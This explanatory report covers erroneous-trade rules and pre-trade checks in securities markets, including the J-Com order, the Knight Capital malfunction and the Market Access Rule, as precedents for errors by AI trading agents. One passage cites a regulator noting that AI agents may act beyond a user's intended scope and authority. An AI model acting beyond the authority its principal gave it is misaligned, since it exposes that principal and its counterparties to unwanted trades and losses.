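# Clearly erroneous trade rules and fat-finger controls in financial markets as precedents for handling errors by AI agents

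## How orders become trades and where errors enter

Under US stock market rules, a trade is clearly erroneous if there is an obvious error in a term such as its price, its quantity or the security traded. Many such trades begin with a fat-finger error, which is a slip in entering an order, such as a wrong digit, a wrong field or a wrong unit. Brokers and exchanges run pre-trade checks, which are automatic tests that an order must pass before it reaches the market. If a bad order passes these checks and executes, the exchange can sometimes cancel the trade or adjust its price. It usually first measures how far the trade's price is from a reference price, which is the price the exchange treats as normal.

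These controls now have to handle orders from AI agents, which are AI systems that take actions for someone, such as placing orders or sending money. Several US platforms opened retail accounts to agents during 2026. Finder's *What happens to your money if your AI trading agent makes a mistake* (2026) counts five: Robinhood, Public, SoFi, Coinbase and Webull. Robinhood's 27.7 million customers had opened more than 70,000 accounts for agents by early July, The Information reported. *Best Practices For Automated Trading Risk Controls And System Safeguards* (2024), from FIA, the trade association for the futures and derivatives industry, says its recommended controls apply to AI as they do to older trading technology. How far that is true depends on the stage of an order at which an error enters and what it takes to reverse the error.

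### From decision to settlement

An order starts with a principal, the person or firm for whom someone else acts. An investor, for example, tells a broker which shares to trade, whether to buy or sell, how many, what type of order to use and, for some types, a price. Any of these terms can be wrong.

A market order is an order to buy or sell at the best available price. According to *Understanding Order Types*, published by the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), a market order generally executes at once, but its price is not guaranteed. A limit order sets the worst price the investor will accept, so a limit order to buy at $10 will execute at $10 or less, or not at all. The notional value of an order is its quantity multiplied by its price, so 1,000 shares at $3 have a notional value of $3,000. Checking this value can catch an extra zero in either number, which makes it ten times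 too large. The check cannot catch a swapped price and quantity, as in the J-Com order of 2005 in Tokyo, because the swap leaves the notional value unchanged.

An order placed online goes to the investor's broker, who chooses where to send it, though investors often assume that they have a direct connection to the market. The SEC's *Executing an Order* lists the options: an exchange, a market maker (a firm that stands ready to buy and sell at publicly quoted prices), an electronic network that matches orders automatically, or the broker's own stock of shares. Routing the order takes time, and the price may move before it arrives.

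An exchange keeps an order book, a list of the buy and sell orders still waiting for a match. Suppose sellers of a stock are offering 500 shares at $3.00, 500 at $3.02, 4,000 at $3.10 and 5,000 at $3.60. A market order for 1,000 shares takes the two cheapest offers and costs $3,010. The sellers on the other side of the trade are the buyer's counterparties. If the buyer types 10,000 by mistake, the order takes every share on offer for $33,410. The last 5,000 trade at $3.60, a fifth above the price of the first, so the error in quantity shows up in the price. A limit order at $3.05 would have bought only 1,000 shares and left the order for the other 9,000 waiting in the book. In a busier stock, with 10,000 shares on offer at $3.00, the same mistake would not have moved the price, and the trade would have looked normal to an outsider.

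Execution fixes the terms of a trade, but the shares and money still have to change hands. In the United States, the market's systems send the trade details to the National Securities Clearing Corporation (NSCC), which handles nearly all share trades between brokers, according to *Clearing & Settlement Services* by its parent company, DTCC. DTCC's *The Lifecycle of a Trade* describes the clearing and settlement that follow. In clearing, NSCC confirms the details with both firms and becomes the central counterparty, so it will complete the trade if either firm cannot pay or deliver. It then calculates the net amount of each security and of money that each firm owes. In settlement, a sister company, the Depository Trust Company, moves the securities from the seller's account through NSCC's to the buyer's, while the firms' banks move the cash. US share trades have settled one business day after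 execution since May 2024, according to Osterrieder's (2025) lecture slides on market technology, so anyone who wants to correct a trade before settlement has about a day.

### Where an error can be stopped

Errors are easiest to catch at entry, where the person placing the order can reread it and the trading software can reject it. IOSCO's *Policies on Error Trades* (2005), a consultation report from the international organisation of securities regulators, calls the participants with direct access to an exchange the first line of defence. The broker and the exchange can each check the order again. FIA recommends a maximum order size at the trader, the broker and the exchange, because each guards against a different risk. Traders base the limit on their own risk tolerance, and brokers base it on a review of what each customer should be able to do. The exchange sets one limit for everyone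 trading a product, aimed at orders large enough to disrupt that product's prices. An order for 10,000 shares may be absurd for a particular customer but routine for the exchange, in which case the broker's check is the last one that could stop it.

A rejection at any of these points does little harm, because no one else has acted on the order. The trader fixes it and sends it again, perhaps at a slightly worse price.

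After execution, a firm can still discover an error by comparing its own records with the exchange's "drop copy", a near-real-time report of the firm's executions. FIA advises firms to make this check frequently. Somebody then has to pay to correct the error. A broker that has mishandled an order will typically enter a second trade on the terms the customer originally wanted, but the market may have moved by then, as the SEC's *Order Exempting Certain Error Correction Transactions From Rule 611 of Regulation NMS* (2007) notes. The exemption lets firms make such corrections even when another market is showing a better price, if they document the error with objective facts and record the correction in a separate error account.

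The alternative is to cancel the trade, which moves part of the cost to the counterparty. If the seller in the example above spent the proceeds from the 5,000 shares sold at $3.60 on another stock and the exchange then cancels the sale, the seller owns those shares again, probably at a lower price, and still has to pay for the new purchase. ICMA's *ERCC* (2024), guidance from the International Capital Market Association for the European repo market (short-term borrowing against securities), likewise says that a cancellation exposes the other side to unexpected risk and may force it into replacement trades on worse terms. FIA prefers to adjust the price where possible, because this changes the trade's value but leaves the counterparty's position and later decisions intact.

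People other than the counterparty also rely on a trade, because exchanges publish its price and other traders act on it. Some have left stop orders, which turn into market orders once the price reaches a chosen level, so one bad price can set off further trades among people who had nothing to do with the original mistake. In a case described by IOSCO, a chain of stop orders in a stock index future sent its price sharply down on the Chicago Mercantile Exchange on 14 July 2003, and the exchange voided some 600 transactions. IOSCO also describes an earlier case in London, where a dealer entered orders worth nearly £300 million on 14 May 2001 when he apparently meant about £3 million. The orders led to several thousand trades, and the FTSE 100 index fell by almost 2.5% during the closing auction. Erroneous prices can also affect the valuation of mutual funds and trigger demands for collateral.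 IOSCO adds that it is unclear how far affected third parties can recover their losses. The longer a trader takes to report an error and the exchange takes to resolve it, the more decisions other people will have made based on a false price.

The timing of settlement can make it impossible to cancel a trade. Under ICMA's guidance, parties can cancel a trade only before the date on which securities and cash first change hands. A repo that settles on the day it is traded therefore cannot be cancelled, and the parties can only agree an equal and opposite transaction.

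### What counts as an error

Under the definition that US markets use, a trade is clearly erroneous if it contains "an obvious error in any term", such as the price, the number of shares or other trading unit, or the identity of the security. This definition appears in *11891. General*, a rule of the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA). FINRA is a not-for-profit, non-governmental body that regulates US broker-dealers, the firms that trade securities for customers and for themselves. Congress authorises its work and the SEC oversees it, as FINRA's *On the Front Lines of Investor Protection* explains. FINRA's *Regulatory Notice 10-04* (2010) describes the definition as consistent with those the stock exchanges had adopted shortly before. FINRA applies its version to trades made away from the exchanges, and only on its own initiative, so a member firm cannot ask for a review.

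To count as clearly erroneous, a trade must contain an obvious error. FINRA holds firms responsible for entering the right price and type of order, and warns that a firm's simple assertion that it made a mistake may not be enough. There must be evidence of the error that other people can examine. For prices, exchanges use numerical guidelines, set as percentage distances from the reference price. FINRA also excludes fraud, so trades made by someone who broke into an account require a different remedy, even if they look bizarre.

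An error in a term is different from a bad decision. An investor who wants 100 shares but types 1,000 has made an error, while one who buys the 100 shares he wanted and sees the price halve the next day only regrets his choice. ICMA makes the same distinction, between "incorrect execution" and "a poor trading decision", and gives an order with too many zeroes as an example of the former. If traders could cancel any trade they regretted, they would keep the profitable ones and cancel the rest at their counterparties' expense. Even after a genuine error, a trader may be tempted to wait and see whether it turns out to be profitable, which is one more reason for markets to insist on prompt requests.

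The line between an error and a regretted choice is harder to draw when the principal has left part of the decision to someone else. In its 2007 order, the SEC defined a "bona fide error" broadly, to include the inaccurate conveyance or execution of any term and the failure to follow a client's specific instructions. It excluded cases where a broker merely disappoints the expectations of a customer who gave a "not-held" order, which leaves the broker discretion over timing and price. When a principal specifies less, an agent has fewer terms to get wrong, so more of the bad outcomes are regretted choices rather than errors.

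### Wrong instructions and wrong execution

Errors of this kind occur when the principal gives a wrong instruction or the agent carries out a correct one wrongly. A customer who types an extra zero into a broker's app gives a wrong instruction, and the broker buys exactly what the customer asked for. Knight Capital, a US brokerage, made an extreme execution error on 1 August 2012. According to a legal commentary on Mondaq, a router running discontinued code sent more than 4 million orders to the market while processing 212 small customer orders, and traded over 397 million shares in 45 minutes.

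A customer's error can also be followed by one at the brokerage. BrokeAndBroker, a blog on securities industry disputes, describes a customer who entered an erroneous order and asked the brokerage to have the trade cancelled, but the brokerage never contacted the exchange.

An agent's error and a principal's own mistake leave different evidence. When an agent has gone wrong, the order differs from the instruction, and anyone with both records can find the discrepancy. The two records match if the mistake was the principal's, and no system records what the principal intended. To catch that kind of mistake, a broker or an exchange must compare the order with something else, such as the market price, the customer's usual order size or a limit the customer set in advance.

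Greg Ruppert, a senior FINRA official, describes AI agents as systems that can plan, make decisions and complete tasks without human intervention. In *Emerging Trend in GenAI*, he points out that they lack the tacit knowledge of human employees and may act beyond the user's "actual or intended scope and authority". Errors can come from the customer's instruction or from the agent. People instruct agents in ordinary language, which can leave out details that an order form would require. "Put 500 into XYZ" could mean $500 or 500 shares, and at $40 a share the second costs $20,000. A human broker who knew the customer might ask which was meant. An AI agent may simply pick one, and it is then debatable whether the customer gave a bad instruction or the agent misread an adequate one. Robinhood's *Agentic Trading overview* warns customers that agents can misinterpret instructions, act on incomplete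 or outdated information, and trade without the customer's direct input on each transaction. Without that input, no person rereads the order at entry unless someone builds in a request for approval.

Finder reports that on 22 February 2026 Lobstar Wilde, a cryptocurrency trading bot, tried to send a small tip to a stranger on X and instead sent its entire holdings, about $250,000 by its own account. An OpenAI employee had set up the bot days earlier with $50,000 and the instruction to "make no mistakes". A maximum transfer size would have caught the error in quantity. Finder also reports that support staff at the brokerage Robinhood can compare what a customer told an agent with what the agent did. This helps to establish afterwards whether the agent departed from its instruction, but it does not help a customer who typed an extra zero into the chat.

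## The J-Com order of 2005 from keystroke to court judgment

J-Com, a Japanese staffing agency, listed its shares on the Tokyo Stock Exchange's market for start-ups on 8 December 2005. That morning a customer told Mizuho Securities, one of Japan's largest brokerages, to sell one share for at least ¥610,000. A Mizuho employee swapped the two numbers and offered 610,000 shares at ¥1 each. J-Com had only 14,500 shares, of which it had offered 3,000 to the public, according to Nikkei's *TSE Mulls Emergency Steps To Prevent Turmoil After Mizuho Sec Blunder* (2005). The order was therefore for 42 times as many shares as existed. UBS Warburg had made a similar mistake in 2001, when it offered 610,000 shares of the newly listed Dentsu at ¥16 instead of 16 shares at ¥610,000.

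The employee entered the order at 9:27:56, and his trading software displayed the warning "Beyond price limit". He pressed Enter twice to ignore it without finding out what it meant. These details come from the Tokyo High Court's findings, as summarised in SOFTIC's *みずほ証券対東証控訴審* (2013), seminar slides from a Japanese software-law centre. Mizuho had never told him how to respond to such warnings, and he had not read the software's manual. A Mizuho spokesman said the warning "shows up from time to time", according to The Yomiuri Shimbun's *Data entry error behind stock order snafu for Mizuho Securities* (2005).

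The warning was a soft block, which the person placing the order can override, unlike a hard block. Four years earlier, the exchange had surveyed its member firms and found that staff were handling warnings on their own judgment. It advised firms to have a supervisor check any order that triggered a warning, but Mizuho did not require a second person to check.

### How a ¥1 order traded at ¥572,000

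The Tokyo Stock Exchange limits how far a share price can move in a day, but it set those limits for a newly listed share only after the first trade, so at 9:27 nothing in its system ruled out a price of ¥1.

J-Com had not yet traded because buyers far outnumbered sellers. When that happens, the exchange displays a "special quote", an indicative price that it raises in steps to attract sellers. The quote began at ¥610,000 and had reached ¥672,000 by 9:20. Mizuho's order supplied more than enough shares for the waiting buyers, and the first trades took place at ¥672,000.

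This opening price set the day's limits at ¥572,000 and ¥772,000, ¥100,000 below and above it. The exchange's rules treated an order priced outside the limits as an order at the nearest limit. The unsold shares therefore stayed in the order book at ¥572,000, as Tokyo Stock Exchange's *To All Investors And Concerned Parties* explains. They traded against each remaining bid in turn, from ¥672,000 downwards, and the price hit the lower limit at 9:30:44.

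### Why nobody could cancel it

A colleague at Mizuho noticed the order and entered a cancel instruction at 9:29:21, 85 seconds after the mistake. By then Mizuho had sold 1,822 shares. The Japan Times reported that Mizuho later attributed ¥40.4 billion of its ¥40.7 billion loss to the failed cancellation.

The failure came from a repair that Fujitsu, the system's developer, had made after a test in February 2000. The repair made the cancellation program stop searching for an order during matching unless a marker in the database identified it as one of a rare type, an order priced outside the daily limits that had also turned an excess of buyers into an excess of sellers. Mizuho's order was of this type, but another part of the system erased the marker after the first round of matching. When the cancel instruction arrived, the program found no marker, treated the order as fully executed and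 stopped. It sent Mizuho a contradictory reply that listed the order as complete but showed only 1,822 shares traded.

Mizuho tried again and failed. The exchange at first told the public that Mizuho had put the wrong price in its cancel instruction, then apologised for that statement four days later.

The exchange's own staff had spotted the order at about 9:28, because their screens listed any order above 5,000 trading units. They phoned Mizuho at 9:29:46 but gave the wrong stock code, and called back nearly a minute later to correct it. Then they waited for Mizuho to cancel. One of them suggested halting trading, but others objected that this would deprive other participants of the chance to trade. By 9:31:29 the order had sold more shares than existed, and by 9:33:25 it had sold three times that number.

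At 9:35:43 a Mizuho employee tried to remove the order by buying the shares. Mizuho's order limit blocked his first attempt, and he then got an order through for only 500 shares. He moved to a terminal supplied by the exchange that had no such limit. The sell order disappeared from the book at 9:37:17. An exchange manager had just decided to halt trading, but dropped the plan when he learned that the order was gone.

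### The buy-back and the cash settlement

Mizuho had bought 467,688 of the shares from itself, and these trades cancelled out. Other investors had bought the remaining 142,311, almost ten times the number in existence. Many had guessed that the seller would have to buy the shares back at almost any price, and their demand pushed J-Com up to its ¥772,000 limit the same day. Mizuho bought some shares in the market but still owed nearly 100,000 that it could not deliver.

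The exchange suspended trading in J-Com the next day. The clearing house, Japan Securities Clearing Corporation, changed the settlement terms to let Mizuho pay cash instead of delivering shares, the first such settlement in 55 years, according to Nikkei. Choosing a price was difficult because J-Com had traded for only one day, at prices that resulted from the error. Nikkei reported that market insiders expected either the closing price of ¥772,000 or the price each investor had paid, possibly with a premium. Mizuho paid ¥912,000 a share, according to Wright's article *Japan* in the magazine Euromoney. An investor who had bought at ¥572,000 made ¥340,000 on each share. Trading resumed on 14 December, after the settlement.

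According to the High Court's figures, Mizuho spent ¥88.6 billion on the cash settlement, which covers about 97,000 shares at the settlement price of ¥912,000. It had sold the shares for little more than ¥572,000 each on average, so the cash settlement accounts for about ¥33 billion of its ¥40.7 billion loss.

### Who profited

UBS made the largest known profit, about ¥12 billion. According to Nikkei, UBS's Tokyo branch received many buy orders from the group's overseas units and stopped trading when it noticed that it had bought more shares than J-Com had issued. Japan's financial services minister criticised firms for exploiting the mistake, and the Japan Securities Dealers Association asked its members to give up their gains. Some smaller brokerages objected that they had broken no law and that markets exist for seizing opportunities.

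Fifty firms gave up ¥20.9 billion, about half of Mizuho's loss, but none of it was earmarked for Mizuho. UBS contributed its ¥12 billion, Credit Suisse First Boston ¥3.3 billion and Morgan Stanley ¥1.1 billion, according to Japan Securities Dealers Association's *「証券市場基盤整備基金」への拠出について* (2006). The money went into a fund for improving market infrastructure, such as backup trading systems, and individual investors could keep their profits, as The Japan Times' *Brokers to give up J-Com spoils* (2006) reported.

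### The litigation

Mizuho wanted the exchange to pay for the failed cancellation. The exchange's rules made it liable to member firms only for intentional harm or gross negligence, and it denied both. Mizuho sued in October 2006 for ¥41.5 billion. On 4 December 2009 the Tokyo District Court awarded Mizuho ¥10.7 billion, and the exchange paid ¥13.2 billion, including interest, two weeks later. Mizuho appealed for more and the exchange cross-appealed, but the Tokyo High Court upheld the award on 24 July 2013. The Supreme Court rejected both sides' appeals in September 2015, which made the High Court's judgment final, according to Mizuho Securities' *The Conclusion of our lawsuit against Tokyo Stock Exchange, Inc* (2015).

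The High Court agreed that the exchange had a duty to provide a system that could cancel orders and had not fully performed it. But it defined gross negligence as failing to prevent a harm that was easy to foresee and avoid, and the software fault did not meet that standard. The fault appeared only when several unusual conditions coincided, the two sides' experts disagreed about how easily Fujitsu could have found it, and the court was wary of judging with hindsight. The District Court had been harsher on this point. It faulted the exchange for not checking that the repaired software had been properly retested, according to *ジェイコム株誤発注事件* (東城 [Tojo], 2010).

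The exchange lost because it had failed to halt trading. The High Court found that securities law and the exchange's own rules required a halt when trading became abnormal, to protect the public and investors. Mizuho argued that this duty arose at 9:28, when staff first saw the order. The court disagreed, because staff could reasonably expect a cancellation to work at that time. By shortly after 9:33:30, however, they could easily see that something was badly wrong, and a halt took about a minute to carry out. The court therefore held that the exchange should have stopped trading by 9:35:00 and that its failure was gross negligence.

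This deadline explains the size of the award. The courts put 70% of the blame on the exchange, and 70% of ¥40.7 billion would be ¥28.5 billion. But they applied the percentage only to losses on trades made after 9:35:

- Mizuho lost ¥40.74 billion on the 142,311 shares that other investors bought, an average of about ¥286,000 a share.
- Those investors had bought 89,898 of the shares before 9:35, which left 52,413 bought afterwards.
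- At the average loss, those 52,413 shares cost Mizuho ¥15.00 billion. Trading and clearing fees brought the total to ¥15.02 billion.
- The court deducted 30% for Mizuho's own negligence, leaving ¥10.51 billion. Another ¥200 million, for lawyers' fees, made ¥10.71 billion.

The result depends heavily on the deadline. If the court had set the deadline at 9:33:25, when Mizuho had sold 43,535 shares, the same method would have given the firm about ¥19.8 billion before fees.

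The 30% deduction reflected the ignored warning, the unread manual, and the lack of instructions, a second check, and a cap to block orders for more shares than existed. 弥永 (Yanaga, 2013) questions this deduction in *システム開発・運用と重過失*, a commentary on the judgment. He argues that if a patient injures himself by accident and a hospital then harms him through malpractice, no one would reduce the hospital's liability because the patient caused the original injury. The objection is strong for the period after 9:35, when Mizuho had been trying to cancel for more than five minutes. But a working size cap at Mizuho would have prevented the whole episode.

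### Which checks would have stopped the order

The table applies four simple checks to the order as the employee typed it and as the customer intended it. The 50% and ¥1 billion limits are illustrative.

| Check | Order as typed | Order as intended |
|---|---|---|
| Quantity no greater than the 14,500 shares in existence | 610,000 shares: fails | 1 share: passes |
| Price within 50% of the ¥610,000 offer price | ¥1: fails | ¥610,000: passes |
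| Notional value at the typed price no more than ¥1 billion | ¥610,000: passes | ¥610,000: passes |
| Notional value at the offer price no more than ¥1 billion | ¥372.1 billion: fails | ¥610,000: passes |

Either of the first two checks would have stopped the order if the employee had been unable to override it. The price check needs a reference price. J-Com had no previous closing price, but its offer price would have served. The quantity check would also have caught an order for 610,000 shares at the correct price of ¥610,000, which the price check would have let through.

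A check on notional value catches a swap of price and quantity only if it uses a price from outside the order. This may be why Mizuho's order limit blocked the attempt to buy the shares back but not the original sale. At ¥1 a share, the sale had a tiny notional value, while a purchase of the same shares at the market price was worth hundreds of billions of yen.

The exchange had no cap on order size because it prioritized speed. An official in its trading system department told Nikkei that checking every order against a limit for each stock would slow the system down.

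### Tokyo's rules since 2005

The industry first responded by tightening the checks at brokerages. In March 2006 the Japan Securities Dealers Association reported on draft rules that would require each firm to set a size above which it could not place an order and another above which a manager had to approve it. In *誤発注の再発防止に向けた適切な受発注管理のあり方等について* (2006), the association also asked exchanges to reject any order for more than 30% of a company's listed shares, to query any order above 5%, and to refuse orders too far from the offer price before a new share's first trade.

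The exchange now requires member firms to limit the size of each order. JPX, its parent company, warns that such limits can miss a malfunctioning program that sends many small orders in quick succession. It says many firms set further limits for automated trading.

Since 30 September 2007 the exchange has also had rules for cancelling trades that result from an erroneous order. They start from the principle that an executed trade should stand, and make an exception only where settlement would be extremely difficult. JPX's *Canceling Executed Transactions* sets out the thresholds, all measured against the number of listed shares. For a company of J-Com's size they would work as follows:

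| Share of listed shares | J-Com equivalent | What the exchange does |
|---|---|---|
| Order above 30% | More than 4,350 shares | Its system rejects the order |
| Order above 5%, up to 30% | 726 to 4,350 shares | It asks the firm to confirm the order, and can suspend matching if the order is wrong |
| Executed trades above 10% | More than 1,450 shares | It halts trading and announces that it may cancel the trades |
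| Executed trades above 20% | More than 2,900 shares | It lets the firm apply for cancellation, normally within 60 minutes of the halt |

Mizuho's order would fail at the first step. A mistaken order for 4,000 shares would get past it, and the exchange would have to find the error by asking the firm.

Even above 20%, the exchange cancels trades only if it expects settlement to fail. It first asks whether the firm can borrow shares from major shareholders or buy them in the market. Between 10% and 20%, it cancels only in extraordinary circumstances, such as a takeover bid that leaves few shares available to borrow. A firm that sold 600 J-Com shares far too cheaply would therefore have to bear the loss, however obvious the mistake. Tokyo decides whether to cancel based on whether the trades can settle, whereas the US numerical guidelines use how far the price was from normal.

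If the exchange cancels trades, it voids every one in the stock from the first caused by the erroneous order until the halt, including trades between investors who had nothing to do with the mistake. They cannot claim compensation from the firm or the exchange unless there was intentional harm or gross negligence. The rules offer limited relief to a customer who, for example, sold shares, spent the proceeds on another stock and can no longer pay for it. The exchange can let that customer repeat the cancelled sale at the original price, up to a set quantity, with the firm that made the error as the buyer. That firm must also pay a cancellation fee based on the value of the trades, and may face a fine or a suspension from trading.

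## Price and size checks before an order is sent

Since 2011, the SEC's Rule 15c3-5, known as the Market Access Rule, has required US brokers to reject orders like the one Mizuho sent. It covers every broker-dealer that can send orders directly to an exchange or to an alternative trading system (a venue that matches orders without being registered as an exchange), even when a customer is using the broker's access. According to Bloomberg Law's *Clearly Erroneous Trades, Circuit Breakers, and Related Developments* (2011), damage from erroneous orders was one of the SEC's main reasons for adopting the rule, which applies whether a person or a malfunctioning computer makes the error.

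### What the law requires

The SEC's *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers With Market Access* (2010) adopted a rule that requires brokers to establish, document and maintain a system of risk controls. A broker must set a credit limit for each customer and a capital limit for itself, and reject any order that would breach either. It must also reject orders that fall outside appropriate price or size limits or look like duplicates. It can apply the price and size limits to each order or to all orders sent over a short period.

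The rule sets no numerical limits, so each broker chooses its own. The rule requires the broker's controls to be "reasonably designed" to keep out orders that appear to be erroneous.

The broker must also keep the checks under its direct and exclusive control. Before the rule, some brokers let customers send orders to an exchange under the broker's name without passing through the broker's systems. A customer in a hurry has an incentive to raise a limit that blocks its order, while the broker has to settle the trades if the customer cannot pay. A broker may run its checks on software from a vendor or an exchange, but it has to set the thresholds itself. The rule lets a broker hand over some regulatory checks to a customer by contract, but not the credit, price and size limits. According to JD Supra's *SEC Issues FAQs on Rule 15c3-5 for Broker Dealers with Market Access*, SEC staff said in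 2014 that the customer must be a broker-dealer, must be better placed to run the checks and must not be trading for its own account.

The EU's version is a technical standard called RTS 6, issued as the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017). Article 15 is more specific than the US rule about which checks a firm must run:

- price collars, which block or cancel orders outside set price limits
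- a maximum order value
- a maximum order volume, meaning the number of shares or other units
- a maximum number of messages, counting new orders, changes and cancellations
- a cap on how many times a trading strategy can repeat, after which the system shuts down until a designated employee turns it back on.

Like the US rule, Article 15 lets the firm set the numbers. The UK kept the text when it left the EU, and Article 15 was still in force there in June 2026.

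RTS 6 covers only algorithmic trading, which EU law defines broadly. The *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (2026) from ESMA, the EU's financial markets regulator, explains that trading is algorithmic if a computer decides any term of an order, such as its timing, price or quantity, even if a person then approves the order. A dealer who types in every term, as Mizuho's employee did, falls outside Article 15, but ESMA still expects his firm to have checks against erroneous orders under more general rules on risk management. The US rule does not distinguish between algorithmic and manual orders.

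ESMA also says firms should not rely solely on an exchange's checks. A firm that gives customers direct electronic access to a market has to apply its own checks to their orders, separate from any the customers run, and only the firm may set or change the limits.

### Seven checks and what they miss

Suppose a customer wants to buy 500 shares of a stock at $40, for a total of $20,000. The reference price is also $40, and the stock trades an average of 200,000 shares a day. The table shows seven checks that the broker might run, with illustrative limits and an order that would fail each one.

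| Check | What the broker calculates | Limit | Order that fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum quantity | Number of shares | 5,000 | 50,000 shares |
| Maximum notional value | Quantity × the higher of the order price and the reference price | $150,000 | 5,000 × $40 = $200,000 |
| Share of average daily volume | Quantity ÷ average daily volume | 2% | 5,000 ÷ 200,000 = 2.5% |
| Distance from the reference price, for a purchase | (Order price − reference price) ÷ reference price | 5% | ($400 − $40) ÷ $40 = 900% |
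| Duplicate orders | Identical orders in the previous 10 seconds | 0 | A second order for 500 shares at $40, three seconds after the first |
| Message rate | Messages in one second | 50 | 400 messages |
| Total exposure | Value of positions and open orders + value of the new order | $500,000 | $490,000 + $20,000 = $510,000 |

The quantity limit needs no market data, so it works even if the broker's price feed fails. Here it blocks an order with two extra zeros but not one with a single extra zero, because 5,000 shares is exactly at the limit. It also ignores the share price, although 5,000 shares cost $5,000 at $1 each and $5 million at $1,000 each.

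The notional limit takes account of price and stops the order with one extra zero. It uses the higher of the two prices because the J-Com order would have passed at its typed price of ¥1. But the same slip in a $4 stock passes, because the order is worth only $20,000.

Comparing the order with average daily volume shows whether the market could absorb it. An order for 5,000 shares is 2.5% of a normal day's trading in this stock, but it would be only 0.025% in a stock that trades 20 million shares a day, and would pass. A newly listed share has no average, and for other shares the average is a poor guide to how many are on offer at a given moment. FINRA (2025), in its oversight report for 2026, criticises firms that set price and size limits without considering the liquidity available and how long the market takes to replenish it.

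The price check stops a purchase order if the customer types $400 instead of $40. For a sale, the broker reverses the subtraction and looks for prices that are too low. A purchase order mistakenly entered at $4 would be harmless because it would wait in the book with no seller willing to accept it. The check misses small errors. If the customer means $40.19 but types $41.09, the price is only 2.7% above the reference price. The check also cannot assess a market order, which has no price, unless the broker first converts it into a limit order at, say, $42.

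If this customer swaps the two numbers and bids $500 each for 40 shares, only the price check stops the order. The quantity is small and the notional value is still $20,000, but the price is 1,150% too high. Mizuho's swap made the price too low and the quantity too high, so a quantity limit would have stopped it.

A duplicate check catches the second order when a customer presses the button again because the app has frozen. It misses a repeat that arrives just after the time limit or differs by one share, and it blocks a customer who wants to place the same order twice. If the duplicates come from a program that resends its orders, the broker can look for a repeated order number. This does not help when a person fills in the form twice, because the second order has a new number.

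The message limit is meant to stop programs stuck in a loop, but it does not stop a single bad order or a loop that sends one order a second, which adds up to 3,600 in an hour. The EU's cap on repeated executions covers slow loops because it counts repetitions regardless of speed. A fast program can also stay under the message limit if it spreads its messages over several connections. FINRA found that some firms did not add up a customer's messages across connections and trading venues.

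Total exposure is the only measure in the table that tracks the combined value of many ordinary orders. If a program keeps sending orders to buy $20,000 of shares, the broker accepts the first 25 and rejects the 26th. The total has to include orders still waiting in the book, because they could all execute at once. The check does not stop an error smaller than the remaining allowance.

None of the seven would detect that the customer had sold 500 shares instead of buying them, or had bought another company's shares at a similar price. ESMA's list of useful controls includes checking that the customer has the necessary shares or cash. This would stop the mistaken sale if the customer owned no shares, but not if the customer already held 500.

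### The checks in sequence

A broker could run the checks as follows for an order with a limit price:

```text
receive order: side, quantity, price
R = reference price
if R is missing: try the next source of prices
if R is still missing: reject

value = quantity × higher of (price, R)

if quantity > 5,000: reject
if value > $150,000: reject
if quantity > 2% of average daily volume: reject
if side is buy and price > R × 1.05: reject
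if side is sell and price < R × 0.95: reject
if an identical order arrived in the last 10 seconds: reject
if this is message number 51 or later this second: reject
if exposure + value > $500,000: reject

exposure = exposure + value
send order
```

The broker adds the order to the customer's exposure before sending it. If it waited for the exchange to report an execution, a fast program could send hundreds of orders in the meantime, each appearing to be within the limit. RTS 6 likewise requires firms to include every order in their calculations immediately. When an order expires or the customer cancels it, the broker subtracts its value. This version treats every order as adding to exposure, although selling shares that the customer already owns would reduce it.

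FINRA suggests that firms choose substitutes for the second source of prices in advance, such as the last sale or the previous day's close, in case the current best bid and offer are unavailable. A later section explains how markets calculate reference prices.

A rejected order needs an explanation that the sender's software can process. The FIX Trading Community, which maintains a common format for electronic trading messages, has separate codes for price, notional value and quantity checks, and links them to Article 15 of RTS 6.

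### Merrill Lynch's limits

An order-size check won't catch errors if its limit is too high. Merrill Lynch paid a $12.5 million penalty in September 2016 after the SEC found that its orders had disrupted the market at least 15 times between late 2012 and mid-2014. In one stock that traded about 79,000 shares a day, the firm's limit allowed a single order for 5 million shares, or about 63 days' normal trading. A limit of 2% of average daily volume would have capped orders at 1,580 shares.

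The same 5 million shares would be a tenth of a day's trading in a stock with a daily volume of 50 million. No single number of shares suits both stocks, so a firm has to set limits for each stock or group of stocks. ESMA expects firms to base their limits on quantitative data and to consider the type of trading, the instrument, the venue, and current prices, liquidity and volatility. It also expects them to take into account AI-generated trading signals, because other software often turns these into orders with no human involved.

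Lower limits also block more genuine orders. If a broker handles a million orders a day and one genuine order in 10,000 exceeds its limit, the broker blocks 100 genuine orders a day, and someone has to examine each one while the customer waits. Traders will then ask for a higher limit. FINRA found that some firms raised credit and capital limits during the day without requiring approval or recording a reason, and did not make sure that temporary increases ended.

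A firm can test its limits by sending deliberately bad orders. FINRA recommends checking whether the limits would stop a large order in a thinly traded or high-priced security. Merrill's 5 million share limit would have failed that test. ESMA asks firms to count how often each check is triggered. A limit may be too high if it has never stopped an order, and staff may be learning to dismiss a check that is triggered all day.

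### Goldman Sachs's options orders

Goldman Sachs had a price check, but it did not apply to the roughly 16,000 erroneous orders the firm sent to the options exchanges on 20 August 2013. (An option is the right to buy or sell shares at a fixed price.) The firm was introducing software to match its customers' options orders with each other. According to the SEC's order of June 2015, a configuration error turned "contingent orders", which Goldman had not intended to send to the market, into live orders to sell at $1.

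Most of the damage came within minutes of the market's opening. About 1.5 million contracts traded, representing 150 million shares. Selling a $5 option for $1 is 80% below the market, so even a very loose price check would have rejected it. But Goldman's price check did not cover orders sent before the opening, as these were. Automatic blocks stopped some of the orders until an employee lifted the blocks, in breach of the firm's written policy.

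The exchanges later cancelled or repriced many of the trades. Goldman lost $38 million, but could have lost as much as $500 million if all the trades had stood. It also paid a $7 million penalty.

FINRA still finds firms that exempt some types of orders from their price checks, including "limit on close" orders, which trade at the end of the day. It recommends applying the checks to every order in every trading session. Before the market opens, when there may be no reliable quotes, a firm can check orders against the previous day's closing price.

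### Knight Capital's small orders

In August 2012, Knight Capital's malfunctioning router made trades that averaged about 100 shares each, so a size limit on individual orders would not have stopped them. The SEC's October 2013 order explains what went wrong.

The router split customers' orders, called parent orders, into smaller child orders and sent them to the market. Knight had stopped using one of its functions, Power Peg, in 2003 but left the code in place. Two years later it moved the code that counted how many shares had traded and stopped the router once the parent order was complete. Knight did not retest Power Peg after that change, which meant that the function, if used, would keep sending child orders after the parent order was complete.

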